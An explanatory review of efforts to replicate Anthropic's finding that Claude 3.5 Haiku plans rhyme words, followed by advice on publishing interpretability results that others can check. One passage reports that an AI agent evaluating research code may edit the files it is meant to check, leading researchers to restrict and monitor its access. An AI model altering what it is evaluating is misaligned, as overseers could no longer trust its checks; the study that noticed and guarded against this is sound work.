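*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, chooses a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Training mostly rewards a language model for predicting the next token, so one might expect it to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end. Because the model is closed, researchers outside Anthropic have had to look for the same behaviour in open models. At least six papers did so between August 2025 and September 2026.

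### How Anthropic traced a rhyme

An attribution graph shows the steps between one prompt and one output word. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to predict. With those parts fixed, a program can calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output word. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

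The graph describes the substitute model, so it only suggests what Claude does. The researchers tested that suggestion by intervening on Claude itself. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes.

In the best-known case, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph traced back from "rabbit", features for the sound of "grab it" fed features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features were active on the line break, which is a token with its own activations, before the second line began. The researchers had expected to find improvisation rather than planning.

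In the main test, a form of steering called suppress and inject, the researchers pushed the "rabbit" and "habit" features to negative values and added a "green" feature from another poem. They intervened at one token of the prompt at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features could also produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops both the rabbit and the comparison with "like". The planned word therefore seems to affect the words that lead up to it.

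Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This presumably means 35 of 50 injections, since 70% of 25 is not a whole number. For example, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The published successes include a line that ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues may have counted this near match as a success, or they may have included that row for its "green" line.

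The 70% measures how well the researchers could impose a word, not how often Claude plans one unprompted. They report only one result on unprompted planning, which is that they found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model had not planned.

Anthropic has since repeated part of the experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it the same couplet and read the line break with a natural language autoencoder, which produced text that mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that text, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions, only at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common, and some of the lines were odd. This extends the claim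 to a second model and method, but the test used only one couplet and was run at the same company with some of the same researchers.

### What outsiders could not rerun

Readers can open Anthropic's graph in a browser and see the "rabbit" features on the line break, but they cannot rerun the experiment because they have neither the model nor its transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that Anthropic's paper also omits the steering strengths and the probabilities before steering, and that its figures are interactive displays without a table of numbers. Building a substitute is slow, since training a cross-layer transcoder for even a modest model takes days on a high-end graphics processor, according to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026).

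Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the result or replicate it on the same model, but they can test whether it generalises to open models. Ready-made tools have made this easier. In August 2025, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) announced a set of open cross-layer transcoders and a new version of circuit-tracer, the library that builds attribution graphs.

### Tests on open models of up to 70 billion parameters

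*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, something inside the model causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, it also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. Forward planning alone is weak evidence of planning, since a model could store the sound "-it", write six words without using it, and retrieve it only when a rhyme is needed.

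The evidence for the claim in the paper's title comes mainly from tasks simpler than poetry. For example, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of such "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always output "a". Strengthening the features for the planned noun made "an" more likely, and ablating them made it less likely.

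The results for couplets were weaker. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under steering and had the steered model fill it in again. The new rhyme was no more likely there than after the original lines, so the wording of the steered lines did not lead up to it. The paper used a separate transcoder for each layer and concluded that Qwen3 models use little planning in couplets, although Jacopin cites it as having reproduced rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders.

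Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer each model, they took the average activations for first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in all 23 models. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

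Steering at that word is ambiguous, because it may only change which word the model is rhyming with. Maar and colleagues therefore also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what was left. If a model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance, the line it wrote leads to its rhyme. All the models passed this test, and Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal from 1 billion parameters upward.

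The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen may be partly about how much preparation counts as planning. A line can pass the completion test because of a phrase that starts two words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen also found features that set up short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

Maar and colleagues are closer to the sceptics on where the plan is located. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026) confirmed the result for Gemma 3 27B by another method in *Where's the Plan?*. They patched activations from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, at all layers of a single token, and counted how often the new line took the source poem's rhyme. Each figure below comes from 100 lines.

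| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the nine other models tested, patching the line break never had an effect above 7%. Yet simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in several of those models, and did so better in larger ones. Rhyme information reaches the line break, but most of the models do not use it from there. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads around layer 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break.

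Model size alone does not explain which models plan at the line break. Llama 3.1 70B does not, though it is more than twice the size of Gemma 3 27B, which does. Maar and colleagues also found such planning in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. How Google designed or trained the Gemma models probably matters too.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried the carrot couplet itself on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it early removed that word and changed both the next token and the words in between. No feature met these criteria, and those for "habit" mattered only at the end of the line. The criteria are strict, but the same model met them on some programming tasks, such as one where it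 placed a comma in preparation for a "1" several tokens later.

### Splitting the claim into three

Jacopin, who also wrote *Planning or Improvisation?*, had seemed to confirm Anthropic's result on very small models in an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). That paper applied suppress and inject to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that the method worked at a single token, which it called the planning site. A table listed Claude's 70% beside 77.7% for Llama, but Claude's figure is a share of lines, while Llama's is the probability of one word after one prompt.

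A note added in July 2026 withdrew the main comparison. The effective token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, whereas Anthropic's was the line break several words earlier. Jacopin then wrote the September paper, first submitted to a track on reproducibility, to find out which parts of the claim hold. It divides the claim as follows:

| Claim | What Jacopin found in the small models |
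|---|---|
| The intervention works at one token and has no effect elsewhere | Yes, in every combination tested |
| That token is the line break | No, it is the last token of the prompt or, in one case, the token before |
| Features for the planned word are active on the line break | None of the tests found them |

The difference matters because a model that improvises would also satisfy the claim in the top row. Pushing a model towards "around" just before it produces a word is likely to work whether or not it planned ahead.

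The September paper covers four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six open transcoders. Jacopin ran the full test on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and used the sixth transcoder only in later experiments. In a typical prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "out", injected one for "around", and repeated this at every token and at eight strengths.

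| Model | Transcoder | Probability of the injected word before | Highest probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 features | 0.000005% | 48% | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 features | 0.0001% | 85% | 806,260 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | 0.00003% | 0.9% | 33,860 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, best of two rhymes | 20,000 per layer | 0.000003% | 0.0005% | 157 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, best of two rhymes | 20,000 per layer | 0.00001% | 0.0002% | 16 |

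Only the top two rows describe an effect that would show up in ordinary text. In the bottom row, the word would still appear only about twice in a million tries.

Jacopin also replaced the injected feature with random ones from the same layer. These usually had their largest effect at the last token too, because a change there has the most direct route to the output. The effect's location is therefore weak evidence about planning. Its size is more informative, since no random feature raised the probability of the word it most promotes above 0.3%, while the chosen features reached 48% in Gemma and 85% in Llama.

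In the suppression half of the method, Anthropic suppressed features that were active, but the features Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the last token in all seven combinations. Pushing an inactive feature below zero adds the opposite of its direction, which is a second form of steering.

### Steering and patching at the line break

These prompts stopped one word short of the rhyme, which left the models little to plan, whereas Anthropic's model had a whole line to write after the intervention. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break after the third line, intervened there, and let the models write the fourth line. Across four combinations, this produced 8,640 lines, including those from control conditions.

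In Gemma 2 2B with the smaller transcoder, the injected word "around" came first in the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and never without steering. The rest of the line continued as usual. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's own rhyme. The intervention had no clear effect on the rhyme six words later.

With steering, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but some of these ended in "around" itself. Without those, the counts were 17 and 23, which is no clear change. Jacopin also excluded every line that contained "around", which left 17 rhyming lines without steering and 0 with it, and concluded that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. The counts don't support that conclusion, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the word, and at the usual rate of about 2% one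 would expect none of them to have the rhyme.

The injected features also differ, because Anthropic found its features by tracing a rhyme backwards through the graph, while Jacopin selected features by the words they promote. When Anthropic injected "green" at the line break, Claude ended the line with it, but when Jacopin injected "around" at the same place, Gemma output it immediately. This may mean that Gemma has no plan to change, or that Jacopin's feature means "say 'around' now" rather than "this line will end in 'around'".

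To look for overlooked features, Jacopin examined every active feature at the line break, at ordinary mid-line tokens and at the last token. Features that promoted the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than at the other positions. This method still identifies features by the words they promote, so it could miss an abstract plan.

Activation patching avoids the problem because it doesn't need features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set different rhymes. Jacopin then copied all the activations at the line break from one poem into the other and had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. That line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with patching and 4 of 1,260 without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4% or more.

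The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word. The patch also had a small effect on the next word. With it, 33 lines opened with the other poem's third-line rhyme word, compared with 4 normally. As in most of Ma and Rui's models, the information was present but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

Jacopin's controls were all cases in which the rhyme should stay the same, such as patching a poem with its own activations. Ma and Rui's results show that this kind of test can also detect a rhyme where the model stores it. In Gemma 3 4B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in 78% of lines, while patching the line break changed it in none. Jacopin could run the test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on poems of the required form.

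### Settings and software that changed the numbers

The choice of injected feature had the largest effect. On Qwen3 0.6B with the 16,000-feature transcoder, Jacopin tried to raise the probability of "myself". The feature that best represented the whole rhyme group raised it by a factor of 3.5, while the feature whose direction was closest to "myself" raised it by a factor of 33,860. The test counts only that one word, and much of the effect of a feature that promotes several similar words probably falls on the others. For another rhyme, the group feature worked better, by a factor of three.

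Someone who tried only one of the two features might conclude that this transcoder is excellent for steering or that it hardly works, depending on which feature they chose. Anthropic's test at each position also used a single "green" feature, and outsiders cannot check how much another choice would have changed the result.

The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between combinations, on a scale that Jacopin had to invent. Leaving out the suppression half kept 96% of the effect in one case and about 7% in another. A failed attempt with one strength and one feature is therefore weak evidence against a published steering result.

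A replication can differ from the original method without saying so. Jacopin reports repeating Maar and colleagues' exact protocol on Llama 3.2 3B and finding that rhyming fell from 60% to 30%, but always used a layer four-fifths of the way through the model. Maar and colleagues searched all layers for the strongest effect and found that last-word steering usually worked in the lower layers. They also measured how often the new rhyme appeared, so a drop in the old rhyme does not test their main result.

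Some of the earlier numbers were wrong because of a coding error. A cross-layer transcoder calculates its features from the input to an MLP layer, but the code behind the April paper used the residual stream after the MLP had added its output. As a result, three rhyme features in Gemma appeared to be active at the last token, with activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. All three activations were exactly zero when calculated from the MLP input.

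Jacopin settled the question by using the transcoder to predict the MLP's output from each reading point. At layer 25, the prediction from the correct point had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output, while the prediction from the wrong point was worse than predicting zero. The error did not affect the steering results, which use only the directions in which features write. But the false activations had looked like evidence that the model represented its rhyme in advance, and nothing in the list of active features revealed the error.

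Other errors were just as hard to notice. Different handling of tokens on Qwen3 made the program measure "self" instead of "myself". Changes in the software that runs the model lowered Llama's headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, although the weights were identical. A reader who reran the April experiment and got 0.687 might have suspected that the reported figure was exaggerated.

### Which explanation fits

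An early version of the September paper concluded that the small models improvise. Reviewers objected that this inferred too much from failed searches, and Jacopin now describes the line-break plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Results from Gemma or Llama can't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about Claude 3.5 Haiku. That would take evidence from Haiku, such as a repeat of the experiment in which steering at the line break fails or works equally well elsewhere.

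The open models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B can rhyme, but changing their activations at the line break makes almost no difference to the rhyme. This contradicts a broader claim that some readers may have taken from the paper, that any language model able to rhyme chooses its rhyme at the line break.

Jacopin most likely got this result because the small models do not store a usable rhyme there. Patching, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features, supports this explanation, and Ma and Rui found the same in small models from three families. Size probably contributes, but the results for Llama and the larger Gemma models show that it can't be the whole explanation. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models in the September paper, but Anthropic has not published its size.

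Patching only the line break could still have missed a plan that the model keeps at the last word of the previous line or spreads over several tokens. Maar and colleagues' steering experiments show that the last word affects the rhyme in every model they tried. Whether the model is planning or just looking back at that word depends on how far ahead the rest of the line adapts, and Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about this.

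The original claim was also narrower than its usual summary. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of their poems, and they published the position-by-position test for only one couplet. Their evidence supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents a rhyme at the line break and writes towards it, which is compatible with everything found in the open models.

Gemma 3 27B is the obvious model to test next. Two groups have shown, with different interventions, that its line break affects the rhyme. Neither has shown that the model represents candidate words like "rabbit" and "habit" there, and not just a sound. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that a patch might work even if the model would not normally read the rhyme from that position. With the transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, a group with enough computing power could trace a rhyme backwards as Anthropic did and suppress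 any features it found on the line break.

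## Publishing results that others can check, and keeping them checkable

Anthropic's rhyme paper gives no steering strengths, so researchers who wanted to retest the result had to search for workable ones themselves. The paper could have listed them in a line or two. Much of the information needed to check a finding is similarly easy for the author to record during the work but slow for anyone else to reconstruct.

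### What to publish with a claim about a feature

Readers first have to be able to find the feature. Neuronpedia has a page for feature 30626 in a GPT-2 Small dictionary, which a language model labelled "URLs and web resource indicators". A full record for it would look like this:

| Item | Entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, with the revision of the weights | Using a converted or retrained copy |
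| Tokenizer | GPT-2's, and whether a start token comes first | Enormous false activations on the first word |
| Reading point | blocks.10.hook_resid_post, counting layers from 0 | Reading the wrong layer, or the wrong side of an MLP |
| Dictionary file | v5_32k_layer_10.pt, in jbloom/GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-32k-resid-post-SAEs | Looking up the index in another dictionary |
| Preprocessing | Recentre and rescale the activations | Giving the dictionary numbers on the wrong scale |
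| Index | 30626 | Describing a feature that nobody can look up |

The page's configuration panel gives the reading point, the dictionary file and the index. An author who cites the page still has to add the model revision, the start token and the preprocessing. It also helps to include a short test sentence and the feature's expected activation on one of its tokens. A reader who gets 0 instead of 4.31 then knows that the setup is wrong before drawing any conclusion about the feature.

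Along with the features chosen for the figure, the author should show a random sample from the same dictionary, drawn before anyone has looked at it, and publish the seed so that others can draw the same sample. The author should also report how many features were left out of the draw. Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of the 4,096 features in their main dictionary because those features were never or almost never active. If 70% of the remaining features were clear and none of the excluded ones were, 62% of the whole dictionary would be clear.

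Interactive charts need a plain data file behind them, with one row per point. Many charts show a value only when the reader hovers over it, and all the values are lost if the script stops working. Key numbers should also be in the text. For example, Bricken and colleagues write that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Someone with a new dictionary can compare it with those figures without opening the chart.

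The reported settings should include every steering strength the author tried, not only the one that worked. Failures should be reported with the total number of attempts. For example, "We traced 40 prompts and 11 gave a usable graph" is much more informative than "some prompts were harder to trace". Baselines should appear in the same table as the main result and use the same measure, so that readers can easily judge whether an effect of 0.02 is large.

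The author should deposit the raw outputs along with the script that turns them into the paper's tables. Readers without a GPU can then recount the results or apply a different counting rule. Text takes little space. For example, the 8,640 lines of verse from the line-break experiment on small models would fit in about half a megabyte. Activations can take much more. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, with 2,304 numbers per token in the residual stream at each layer, so a million tokens would need about 120 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Depositing activations for the features and examples that the paper discusses is usually enough.

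OpenAI did something close to this in 2023, when it released labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 with the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The release includes a file of examples for each neuron. Each file holds the neuron's top examples, random examples from several activation ranges and a completely random sample, according to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A reader can use these examples to check a label across the neuron's activation range on a laptop.

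### A whole dictionary released with the paper

Anthropic's feature browser for *Towards Monosemanticity*, released in October 2023, is an early example of publishing a whole dictionary with a paper. Readers can look up any feature from the 90 dictionaries and see its examples, the words it promotes and the effect of ablating it on those examples. A second view shows every feature active on each token of 25 texts, which makes it easier to notice features nobody thought to look for.

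The paper analyses four features in detail, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). Bricken and colleagues say these are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", because they needed features whose subject a simple program could recognise. A program can identify Hebrew by its characters, but they could not easily write one to recognise text about fantasy games.

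They therefore tested typical features separately. One of the team scored examples drawn from the full range of activations of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. The judge was an author and scored only a small sample, but the paper includes the scoring rules and the browser can sort features at random. Readers can therefore repeat the test with other judges, and the team encourages them to do so.

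The browser also includes features from a baseline, a dictionary trained on a copy of the model after the team had shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix. Many of these features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". The team could not find sensible interpretations for the rest and invited readers to look for themselves. A claim to have found no pattern is normally one of the hardest to check, because the author has nothing to put in a figure, but here anyone can open the features and look for one.

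Anthropic also asked outside researchers for comments and published them with the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model with public weights and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. In Anthropic's main dictionary, 7% of the features were classed as rare, but under a much stricter definition. Nanda released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial, so others could examine the difference.

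### How tools stop working

Feature pages and notebooks help readers check a result only while they still load and run. Lucid, the library OpenAI used to make the images in Microscope, shows how a notebook can break without anyone editing it. According to its README, Lucid does not support TensorFlow 2, the later version of Google's machine-learning software. Users of Colab, Google's hosted notebook service, had to add a command that selected version 1. Google has since dropped version 1 from Colab and the command no longer works, according to a reply in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab with tensorflow*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

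Ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's repository as archived and its last code change as February 2023. People can still read and copy the code, but its owners have closed it to changes. Lucid's licence lets anyone adapt it, and a volunteer project called Lucent (*torch-lucent*) has moved it to PyTorch, now the more common software. Lucent's developers describe it as "pre-alpha" and have no connection with the original team. Ports also need checking against the original because they can be inexact, as the PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 was.

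It is less certain that Microscope still runs and that every neuron's page loads. OpenAI's announcement has no notice of closure, but it dates from 2020. An author who cites neuron 4c:447 should save its images with the paper and give the link as an extra.

Working material can also be hard to find. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah recommended the notebooks that accompany several Circuits articles. A reader who tried to reproduce some of the results replied that finding the notebooks had taken longer than expected, because searching the articles for "colab" turned up nothing. The links were buttons further down the page, and a search for "notebook" would have found them.

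OpenAI's GPT-2 release had several problems. The files are on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and OpenAI's README suggests signing up for an Azure account if you get an access error. One set of files lists the neurons most strongly connected to each neuron, but the repository doesn't define the format. In August 2023 OpenAI also announced that it had computed the activations using a slightly different version of one function than GPT-2 uses. For GPT-2 Small, the typical error was 0.009, and one value in a thousand was wrong by more than 0.17. Errors of this size hardly affect a strong activation, but they can change whether a neuron near zero counts as active. A reader who reruns GPT-2 correctly will get numbers that differ from the stored ones, and could easily blame their own setup.

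When Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in September 2024, it had 15 open issues and had not changed since March. Maintenance had slowed by then, though the viewer may still work. Copies have preserved part of the release. Neuronpedia began with OpenAI's data and code for GPT-2 Small, and the PyPI package *automated-interpretability* is an unofficial update of OpenAI's labelling code.

Copyright can limit access to the training text even when the code is still available. Bricken and colleagues trained their models on the Pile instead of Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce. A rerun on the uncopyrighted version of the Pile that Willison describes would use different text and could miss features for the removed material. Authors who can't share a dataset because of its licence could publish a list of document identifiers and a checksum (a short code computed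 from a file's contents), which would at least let readers check whether their copy matches.

### Copying Neuronpedia's pages or its data

Many recent papers link to Neuronpedia, and those links depend on the site staying online. According to Lin's 2025 announcement of the open-source version, a research group can avoid depending on the public site by running its own copy or by exporting its data in a form that other copies can import.

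| | Running a copy | Exporting data |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing stored examples and labels | Yes | Yes, after importing them into a copy |
| Testing new text and steering | Yes, with hardware that can run the model | No |
| Upkeep | A server, a database and software updates | Storage |
| Access for other readers | If the group makes its copy public | If somebody hosts the files |

Running a copy of Neuronpedia preserves more than exporting files does, but it is more likely to fail because someone has to keep paying for the server and updating the software. A copy that connects to Neuronpedia's public demonstration database also still depends on the site. Exported files need almost no maintenance. In March 2025, the public collection covered 11 models and held more than 60 million features and other items, with over 3 billion stored activations. That is about 50 activations per item, which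 is enough to review the examples on a page but not to search for rare second meanings.

For a paper, the safest choice is probably to export the data for the features it discusses, deposit the files with the dictionary's weights, and treat the live page as a convenience. The export and import tools were unfinished at the time of the announcement. Lin named poor documentation as the biggest risk to the project, since people cannot use code they don't understand. The team put most major changes on hold for two months to prepare the code for public release.

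### Reviewing a project by running its code

Authors rarely notice what is missing from their release, because everything runs on their own machines. Reviewers could find out by running the code, but few have the time. Bai and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this checking. Their sample included ten projects written by people, ten in which AI research agents repeated an experiment from a published paper, and ten in which agents investigated an open question, such as which parts of a model respond to sarcasm.

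The evaluator, called MechEvalAgent, is a set of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. They do three jobs:

- compare the project's plan, code and conclusions to see whether they agree;
- run the code, then repeat the experiment without access to the report, so that they cannot copy the expected answer;
- test whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

Each job has a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Three human experts, one per project, answered the same questions, taking 2.2 hours per task on average. They identified 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the questions. Versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45%, including one that could read the whole repository.

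Some failures were easy to miss. In one project, the code meant to validate examples only checked whether a word was on a list, not whether the example suited the task. The problems also went beyond broken code, since 80% of projects had at least one failure of consistency or of following instructions, including conclusions that rested on too little evidence.

The 51 extra failures should be read with some caution. The experts rated the evaluator's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but all three had co-written the study. Each also rated only one of the evaluator's three runs, whereas a failure in any run counted against the project, so some of the 51 may come from runs that nobody rated. The study's development also showed that an agent checking a repository may edit the files it is supposed to check. Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access and monitored the files for changes. Anyone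 running a similar check can protect the original files by working on a copy.

### Experiments that others can rerun

Failures also occur because one experiment often uses several libraries, each with its own names for the parts of a model. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that divides an experiment into steps, such as recording activations, patching them and measuring the result. Each step lists its inputs and outputs, and Murano stops before a step whose inputs are missing. Murano also gives each model component a standard address. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` is the query (one of the inputs to an attention head) of head 3 in layer 5, at the last token.

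To test it, they repeated parts of two well-known studies. They used new code, so these are replications by the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, although the paper calls them reproductions. The first replication concerns the task from the patching dispute, in which GPT-2 Small has to output "Mary" rather than "John". A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and other heads that make them less likely to copy "John".

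Patching individual heads confirmed that the three name movers had the strongest effect. The claim about the guiding heads held for only two of the name movers. Patching the guiding heads' influence on those two lowered the score for the right answer by 29% and 23% of the possible range, but patching their influence on the third raised it by 5%. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages raised the score from 3.484 to 3.520, although one might expect a large drop. Other heads may have taken over their role. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude only that this result does not show the name movers to be necessary.

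The second study concerns directions that separate true from false statements in LLaMA-2-13B. Adding such a direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for "true" and "false", compared with 85% in the original. Subtracting it from true statements closed 98%, compared with 97%. The results of a related comparison of classifiers matched the original less closely, with one of 24 accuracy figures differing by more than 10 percentage points. The paper reports the partial failures alongside the successes, which is more useful than a statement that the findings replicated.

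Murano can detect a missing input, but it cannot check whether the experiment tests the claim. Its save function also skips some types of result, so an author should check that the saved files are complete before depositing them. Because Murano relies on other libraries to load models and read activations, a change in one of them could break old experiments, as happened with Lucid. Recording the version of every library makes this less likely, and the deposited outputs remain readable even if an experiment stops running.

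### Who does the checking

Replications are hard to publish, which discourages people from doing them. BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, created a track for replications in 2026. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) invites papers of up to six pages that repeat an established result and add something new, such as random baselines, effect sizes or tests on new models. Reviewers and authors stay anonymous to each other.

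Alongside the track, BlackboxNLP (2026) ran a reproducibility challenge with four themes: stronger baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, generalisation to other models or tasks, and better evaluation. The organisers said the aim was to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity, but they welcomed negative results. Submissions closed at the end of July, decisions were due on 8 September, and the workshop was to take place in Budapest on 28 or 29 October. Both announcements date from before the deadline and contain no results, so they are evidence only that replications now have a venue.

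A workshop paper still stays the same after publication. Lan and colleagues want review to continue for as long as people use a result. They propose a public platform for work that does not fit into a paper, such as failed replications, small extensions and criticism. Much of this work already exists, but it is scattered across chat servers, social media and private messages, where others cannot find it and a server's owner may delete it. Over time, the community would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines.

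The platform would also record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. For example, anybody who had already built on the withdrawn comparison in Jacopin's first rhyme paper would find the later note only by chance. With recorded dependencies, the platform could warn them.

Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which since 2001 has listed the minimum information that a report on gene-activity measurements must contain. A similar list for features would look much like the record for feature 30626 above. One objection is that interpretability researchers do not yet agree on what good evidence looks like, so early rules might entrench bad habits. Lan and colleagues partly accept this, and want guidelines to cover only minimal requirements, stay open to revision and leave room for exploratory work.

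They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Bai and colleagues' study provides some evidence for this, as the evaluator seemed to find even more problems without a checklist, although they report this only as an informal observation. A paper can also meet a requirement without meeting its purpose, for example by including a random baseline that is far too weak, or code that runs without errors but silently uses only the first 20 examples. Reviewers can use a checklist to find omissions, but they still have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

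Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would also need people to use it. Volunteers have contributed to Neuronpedia before. In its 2023 online game, players wrote more than 10,000 labels for GPT-2 neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The team closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. Writing a label takes a few minutes, whereas Bai and colleagues' experts took over two hours to check a project, even with finished code to start from.
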